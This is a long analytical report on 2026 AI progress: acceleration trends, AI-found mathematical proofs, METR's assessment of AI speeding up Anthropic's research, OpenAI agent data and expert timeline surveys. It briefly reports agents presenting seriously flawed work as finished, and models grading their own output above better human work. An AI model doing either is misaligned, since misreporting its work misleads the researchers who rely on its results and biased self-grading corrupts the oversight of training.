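A bend in a graph is easy to see after the fact, so in April 2026 Epoch AI tested rival curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML puzzles. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the results of early models and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models, mainly over the next six months. It then added another model to the early group and repeated the process.

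The candidates included a straight line, which means constant progress, and a hyperbola:

$$y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$$

A hyperbola climbs faster and faster and becomes infinite at the date t₀. A straight line predicted worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures, which Epoch AI calls strong evidence of acceleration. A single line did best on the fourth, WeirdML, but that measure has only a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend would have been hard to detect.

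Two straight lines best fit the other three measures, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit almost as well, and the data were insufficient to determine which description was right. The difference matters a lot for forecasting. Two lines would mean that the field found a better method and has since improved steadily at a new rate, while a curve that keeps steepening would lead to superintelligence much sooner. Epoch AI also warned that its three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning.

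### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest results have come from mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems with definite answers, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the September 2026 model scored 98 percent, so the tier is no longer useful for comparing leading models.

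By then models were solving problems that nobody had solved. In May OpenAI's model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a question about points in a plane. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and predict infinite speeds. Its proof let an outside force act on the fluid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports 706 further results on one day in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger Navier–Stokes proof, in which a calm fluid reaches infinite speed without any outside force.

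The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is about the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

Both forms hold when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The product on the right runs over the primes, so the function carries information about them. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the negative even integers, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is ½. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of a file is the intended one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how, on 21 November, the Lean community used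 two independent tools to confirm that it was, then ran separate checkers on the proof itself.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that language models can do more than repeat known answers, because there was no published proof to repeat. The claim that they only recombine known ideas is harder to dismiss. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that had also seemed out of reach. He said people had toyed with these ideas but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. A good deal of mathematics is done by recombining ideas in this way. Keating thought at first glance that the Riemann proof looked "completely different", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

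It may take months to find out whether the proof contains a new idea. In March, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, the proof's 17 million lines should contain one of those. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. The problem may also have been solvable without AI, since Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a draft of a 900-page proof written without it, which mathematicians are still checking.

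So the recombination argument is no longer a good reason to expect a ceiling in mathematics. It may still be relevant to choosing the problem or the approach, which a person did in the Riemann case.

### Work that no program can mark

A proof checker lets a model with a low success rate solve a problem by making many attempts. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 attempts have a better than 99 percent chance of producing a valid proof. Without the checker, the model would have no way to pick out that proof from the other plausible arguments.

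Epoch AI has tested language models on its own work, for which no checker exists. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks, including rebuilding a web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. A task counted as complete only if Ho would want to use the result, and the language models failed all three. Epoch AI then assembled a larger set of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

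*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task in Epoch AI's November round. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines benchmarks and does not capture the difference between the two models on Epoch AI's own tasks.

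The "none on any task" result is less final than it sounds. A report that is 82 percent right can still be unusable, and removing the last few faults may take one more model generation or several. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in about three weeks. Epoch AI's staff are also only one group of graders, and their requirements for this kind of work are unusually exacting.

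METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that need judgment to its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Poor grading matters because one way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work is to have a model mark the answers. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so training on such marks would reward worse work.

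### Extrapolating across the gap

If models are worse at judgment by a constant factor, forecast dates change little. Naam calculates that the 80 percent time horizons implied by the benchmark trend are 33 times longer than those OpenAI has recorded in its own research, and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months each is a delay of 18 months. Part of the gap may also come from differences in whose work was timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone familiar with the work, the 5-to-18-fold difference in completion time that METR found between contractors and staff would explain most of the gap.

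A slower growth rate would matter far more. Suppose that models can now do untidy work that takes a person one hour, and that a forecaster wants to know when they will manage a working year, about 2,000 hours. That takes 11 doublings:

| Doubling time on untidy work | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.3 years |
| 7 months | 6.4 years |
| 12 months | 11 years |

Kwa's messy tasks improved at about the same rate as the tidy ones, which favours the first row. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, but OpenAI's measurement used real research jobs, whereas Kwa's messy tasks were exercises. METR's staff counted no successes on work like designing a useful evaluation, so there is no trend to extrapolate there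 yet.

Only part of AI research can be checked automatically. A new training method can be scored, as a proof can, so a model can try thousands of small variations and keep the best. But experiments on the largest models take weeks and a great deal of computing power, so someone has to decide beforehand which few are worth running, and an automatic checker can't make that decision.

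## Evidence from AI companies that AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their models to write training code, run experiments and find faults in the next model. If each model makes that work faster, its successor arrives sooner and speeds the work up again. Progress could then speed up even if the companies' supply of chips grew no faster than before. People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, though some reserve the term for AI that designs its successor without human help. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which the loop produces many years' worth of progress in months.

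The loop can also weaken, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. In this invented example, building the first model takes 12 months, and each new model makes research 50 percent faster. The columns differ only in how much more work each model needs than the one before.

| Model | Same work | 20% more work | 80% more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
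| Second | 8.0 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Third | 5.3 | 7.7 | 17.3 |
| Fourth | 3.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 4.9 | 24.9 |

If the work stayed the same, an unlimited number of models would fit into three years, which is impossible because training and testing always take time. In the last column, AI helps researchers a great deal, but progress still slows down. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a formal version of this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, July 2026).

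Kokotajlo's argument about automated researchers depends on AI speeding up AI research, since models that can't learn on the job might still help people find a way to build models that can.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, hiring and code, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its released models.

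The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models are important to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after it. The internal models kept improving after the jump, which makes a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely.

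*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers errors in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choices behind the analysis. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might have understated its earlier scores, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Naam attributes much of the speed-up to Anthropic catching up with the leaders, which would make Anthropic's record a poor guide to how fast the whole field is moving.

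METR also considered the other evidence, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They limited this judgement to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. The news agency AP reports that METR warned that messier work might not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger.

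The team found no shortage of ideas, computation or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in the result.

Readers can't check most of this evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The public can examine the benchmark trend in outline, but has to rely on METR's judgement about what caused it.

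Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one of the indicators in that version. Whether the speedup has reached two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models may already have crossed that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed it by now. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after reading METR's findings.

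### What caused the speed-up

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computation every year, but its use had also grown steadily before October 2025, when progress was slower. METR guessed that AI's help now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate.

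This 80 percent figure is a subjective estimate, and the team was very uncertain about it. The team thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and their analysis doesn't establish how much AI added. This is compatible with METR's finding about computation. Besides the chips used to train a model, researchers need many more to test ideas on a smaller scale, so Anthropic could have greatly increased the computation for experiments while its training runs grew at the usual rate.

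Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula to show how much this could matter:

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

L is research labour by people or AI, and C is the computation available for research. If C had followed its earlier trend, AI would have had to multiply labour by about 3.5 to double the rate of progress. If the company had doubled both labour and computation, the rate would also have doubled, with labour responsible for 55 percent of the gain. Some of the added labour came from new employees, so AI's share of the gain would be lower still, and Tadepalli puts it at less than half.

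He starts by arguing that when AI makes researchers faster, extra chips for experiments become more valuable, so a company should buy more of them. But in that case AI's help caused the extra spending, so credit for the faster progress can't be cleanly divided between AI and the chips. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask what the loop needs to continue. A shortage of chips or money would slow the loop if it needs research computation to keep growing faster, but would matter much less if AI labour can mostly sustain it alone.

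OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller acceleration. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is about 17 percent higher. The comparison may understate the acceleration because the two periods overlap and Epoch AI's includes the rapid early progress of reasoning models. Even so, it gives no sign that the pace of progress at OpenAI has doubled.

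### Why personal productivity is not company progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort.

Even an accurate report of a twelvefold gain would not mean that Anthropic's models improve 12 times faster. People may be thinking mainly of the tasks they give to AI. Suppose those tasks used to take 60 percent of someone's time, AI makes them 12 times faster, and the other 40 percent is unchanged. The whole job then goes

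$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/12} \approx 2.2$$

times as fast. If everyone at the company gained this much and computation for research stayed on its old path, Tadepalli's formula would give an increase in the rate of progress of only about 1.5 times. If staff really did all their work 12 times faster, including meetings and thinking, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast.

The extra experiments may also be less valuable than the old ones. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more. Presumably they had skipped the ideas they thought least likely to work. And however quickly someone writes the code, any experiment has to wait for chips.

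Anthropic tests each new model on the narrow task of making a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast, Tom's Hardware reports. But METR estimates that the company's models overall were improving only about twice as fast as before.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR started another trial with newer tools in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The loss of the programmers who most depend on AI probably made its benefit look smaller. In a survey by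 METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

The amount of code a company produces is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as they had before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, since the code may be wordier or worse than before. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

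Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes making such claims precise by considering whether a company would trade all its AI assistance for technical staff who could get four hours of work done in every hour. It describes a real fourfold gain of this kind as very unlikely at the time. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling the rate of progress with computation on its old path would require a 3.5-fold gain. If METR is right that the rate of progress had doubled by October, then either AI's help had grown a great deal since April or other inputs accounted for much of the increase.

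### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published more of its data than Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, the company estimates how often its coding agents complete researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The results depended heavily on the kind of work:

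| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Better models explain only part of the improvement over time. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and they may have changed their choices as they learned what works, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports. Such changes could bias the trend in the success rate upward if the researchers learned to avoid hopeless requests, or downward if they became more ambitious.

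Researchers value the agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, they said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computation. In another poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

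An agent can save a researcher a lot of time even if it usually fails. Suppose a job takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46 percent of the time, and checking the agent's result takes 15 minutes. If the researcher starts over after every failure, the average time is 15 minutes plus 54 percent of three hours, or about 1 hour 52 minutes, which is 1.6 times as fast as working alone. The calculation leaves out partial successes that save some time and unnoticed mistakes, which can waste much more than 15 minutes.

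### Sixteen minutes or two hours

Naam thinks the company data undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Naam calculates from OpenAI's figures that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. For Google's Gemini Argon model, similar data published by the company put the figure at about nine minutes. Benchmark trends imply that OpenAI's models should reach the same success rate on tasks of roughly nine hours, and Google's on tasks of roughly six.

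An 80 percent success rate is a strict standard, and it gives a very different picture of the trend from a 50 percent one. METR's method for finding a time horizon can be applied roughly to the two success rates that OpenAI published for each month. Treating the tasks as three and six hours long gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
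| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon barely changed, which is consistent with Naam's view that OpenAI's real-world progress has been slow. But the 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is a little slower than METR's recent benchmark trend and faster than its original one. These estimates come from a rough fit to only two data points per month, and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks while continuing to fail at many short ones. This could happen if unclear instructions and particular kinds of work increasingly cause their failures, rather than the length of the task.

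To replace a company's researchers, agents would need to succeed far more than half the time, so Naam's figures count against the idea that an Automated Coder is already here. But agents that fail half the time could still speed up research, as long as staff can easily spot the failures. METR found that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI assisting people, with few fully independent contributions. The two sets of evidence are therefore compatible, because AI could double the rate of progress even if it were reliable alone for only a quarter of an hour.

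This also limits how far the loop can go in its present form. People still have to define the tasks and check the results, and this work will fill more of the working day as agents take over the rest. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI made the same point in September about tasks that are hard to automate, and added that computation could become a tighter limit once other bottlenecks ease. In the earlier example of an employee with a twelvefold gain on 60 percent of the job, making those tasks infinitely fast would raise the overall speedup only from 2.2 to 2.5 times, so any further gain would have to come from the other 40 percent.

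### Choosing which experiments to run

A large part of that remainder is research taste, the judgement of what to try. OpenAI's staff still rate their own judgement above the models'. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and they sometimes present seriously flawed work as finished. When OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come from, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still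 credited people with every idea they named.

These are small samples of people's opinions about their own importance, so they are probably biased. But they offer some evidence about whether AI helps produce new ideas, which METR's benchmark index can't measure. The index shows that Anthropic is improving current kinds of models faster, but most of that could come from doing familiar work more quickly. To discover a missing method such as continual learning, AI would also have to contribute new ideas, or free enough of people's time for them to have more. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers believed that people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

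## Surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they are few and have a stake in the answer. Several organisations have asked larger groups when AI will match or surpass human workers, and most of the dates given are well after 2030.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times. It held the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (dates from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The scientific society AAAI (2025) polled 475 people, most of them academics, about scaling. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members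 answer new questions every month. On the website Metaculus, anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. The news site Cybernews ran a small poll in October 2026, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes.

| Who answered, and when | People | Response rate | Question | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | When "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (HLMI) | 2061 |
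| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | HLMI, same wording | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI, same wording | 2047 |
| | | | When all occupations will be fully automatable | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | HLMI, same wording | 2042 |
| | | | When all occupations will be fully automatable | 2098 |
| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 | – | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will yield AGI | No date; 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
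| Metaculus, early 2026 | Open to all | – | "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" | November 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Panel of about 340 | By invitation | When most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Panel of about 60 | By invitation | Same question | 2047 |
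| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | – | How soon AGI will arrive | 2029–2031 |

### From 2061 to 2042

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in that period. (AI Impacts first gave 2059 for the 2022 survey, but its later paper gives 2060.) OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2023 the date had moved 13 years earlier. It moved another five years earlier over the next 14 months. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

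The 2042 figure comes from answers given well before it was published. When these researchers responded, OpenAI's first reasoning model was three months old, and they had not seen any of the mathematical results of 2026.

None of these dates is simply the middle researcher's guess. Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points and then averages the curves:

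$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the chance that researcher i gives to HLMI existing by year t, and the published date is the year when F reaches one half. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90, 80, 30, 10 and 5 percent. The average is 43 percent but the median is 30 percent, so 2040 looks much closer to the halfway date with the average than with the median. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data and found that switching from averages to medians changes the results a lot, while the shape of the fitted curves hardly matters. He had very little confidence that medians would be an improvement, but was much surer that AI Impacts should show the range of answers along with the combined date.

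Forecasts varied widely. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years and those from North America in 74, though both groups had published at the same conferences. The combined 2023 forecast also spanned decades, with a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. It defined HLMI as a machine that could do every task, including physical ones, which Zvi Mowshowitz called "a very high bar" in *AI Impacts Survey*.

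### Every task or every occupation

All occupations should logically be automatable by the time high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, yet researchers surveyed in 2023 predicted that full automation of occupations would come 69 years after HLMI, and those surveyed in 2024 predicted 56 years. AI Impacts randomly assigns the versions of its questions, so the gap can't come from different sorts of people answering each one.

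Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap either, if respondents followed the instructions. AI Impacts told both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions lead up to the date may contribute.

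The questions leading up to the final one are a plausible cause of the difference. Researchers who got the occupations version first dated the automation of several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a difficult example in mind when they dated the automation of *all* occupations. Researchers who got the HLMI version had no such list, and "every task" may have made them think of short, well-defined pieces of work.

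Thinking through a list of occupations also makes it obvious how many of them AI has to master. If AI has a 95 percent chance of mastering each of 20 groups of occupations by some date, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36 percent chance of mastering all of them. Someone who imagines one very capable machine may never make that calculation. Adamczewski suggests, with only moderate confidence, combining the two sets of answers as if they were replies to one question, which would put the date somewhere between 2042 and 2098 for the latest survey. A combined date would also hide the most useful thing the gap shows, that many respondents don't have a settled view.

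A subtler change in wording also moves the dates. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents name the year in which HLMI reaches a given probability, while others give the probability that it will exist after a given number of years. Those who give probabilities expect HLMI later. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years, with the definition held constant. One likely reason is that people who are unsure whether something will happen in 20 years can give a cautious 20 percent, whereas those asked when it will have a 50 percent chance must commit to a year. AI Impacts uses both versions and pools the answers, so its published dates fall between the two.

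Definitions have also changed between surveys. For a survey held in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Their *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a halfway date of around 2040 to 2050. The latest AI Impacts survey gives a similar date, 2042, for a far more capable machine. Another team repeated the AI Impacts survey in 2019 with a different definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the 2019 data with the main series.

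### The people who didn't reply

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. About nine in ten of those invited gave no date, and they may think differently from those who did. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the 2023 survey, and would have answered it differently.

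AI Impacts has taken sensible precautions to limit bias in who replies. Its invitations obscured the topic, and it paid respondents and sent many reminders. For 2023 it also compared the demographics of people who replied with those of people who didn't. Of the respondents who saw a typical question, 96 percent answered it. Low response rates are also common in surveys of this size. An analysis of 199 online surveys led AI Impacts to expect a response rate of about 10 percent when organisers invite more than 20,000 people. But people who reply can have the same mix of ages and countries as people who don't and still hold different opinions about the future of AI.

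Suppose that researchers who expect HLMI earlier than the median researcher does are one and a half times as likely to reply to the survey as the others. The median respondent would then be at the 42nd percentile of the whole field instead of the 50th. That would make the survey's date somewhat too early, but only a much stronger bias would turn a true date of 2070 into 2042.

Nonresponse could also bias the date in the other direction, making it too late. AI Impacts finds its respondents through publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less in the venues it draws from. Portfolio reports that these companies' researchers are probably underrepresented, and they tend to expect faster progress.

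The trend is more reliable than any single date if the surveys' bias stayed constant. It may not have, since the response rate fell by half between 2016 and 2024. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, so part of the 13-year shift could reflect a change in who was surveyed, although ChatGPT is the more obvious explanation.

### What three quarters of AAAI's respondents doubted

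AAAI asked respondents how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76 percent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". People arguing about scaling often cite this figure, usually as proof that experts think language models are a dead end, but that claim is broader than the one respondents judged.

"Current AI approaches" most naturally means everything that goes into present systems, including reinforcement learning and tool use, though some respondents may have pictured only a larger text predictor. The question does not cover whether scaled models could automate AI research and find the missing ideas themselves. A researcher who expected that could reasonably have answered "unlikely", because AGI would have come from the new ideas rather than from scaling current approaches.

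AAAI published the result in March 2025, only six months after the first reasoning model came out, so opinion may have shifted since. In the Cybernews poll, 52 percent of researchers thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19 percent thought present methods were enough, and 26 percent thought they might be. The questions are too different, and the later sample too small, to measure a change, but doubt about current methods was still common in October 2026.

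People who doubt current methods may still expect AGI soon. In the same poll, 22 percent of respondents said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and another 19 percent within three to five. Together these make up 66 percent of the sample. Since 52 percent of the sample said a breakthrough was needed, at least 18 percent must have held both views. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

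Cybernews defined AGI loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Many of the researchers think such a system already exists, which is a reason to be careful in interpreting the dates they gave. The respondents had all published or contributed to AI papers, but an online survey of 103 people is weak evidence about the field.

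### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by asking the same people repeatedly. Its experts, chosen for their credentials, are highly cited computer scientists, staff at AI companies, economists and policy researchers. For comparison, it also recruited members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel is due to run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Panel members explain their forecasts in writing, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's first paper, draws on 1.7 million words of these explanations.

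*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the panel's first forecasts, made in 2025. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI did so in 2026. The experts expected substantial progress, but the great majority of their forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

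The institute first asked for an AGI date in April and May 2026. Under its strict definition, AI must beat very good professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short can delay the date. The definition also limits cost, so a system that did all office work brilliantly at six times a person's wage would not count. In a footnote, the institute describes the event differently, as AI beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who answered with that version in mind would probably have given a later date.

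The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. On the condition that they do, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of agreement by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80 percent gives rough overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent, and the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, with a slightly earlier median of 2047 on the same condition.

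Because the question is about what panel members will agree on, the forecasts include the delay between the arrival of AGI and its recognition. Such questions can also confuse readers. In the institute's first wave, panel members forecast whether their colleagues would classify progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first presented the answers as the chances of each scenario. But someone who was certain that progress would fall halfway between moderate and rapid might predict that the panel would split evenly between the two. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

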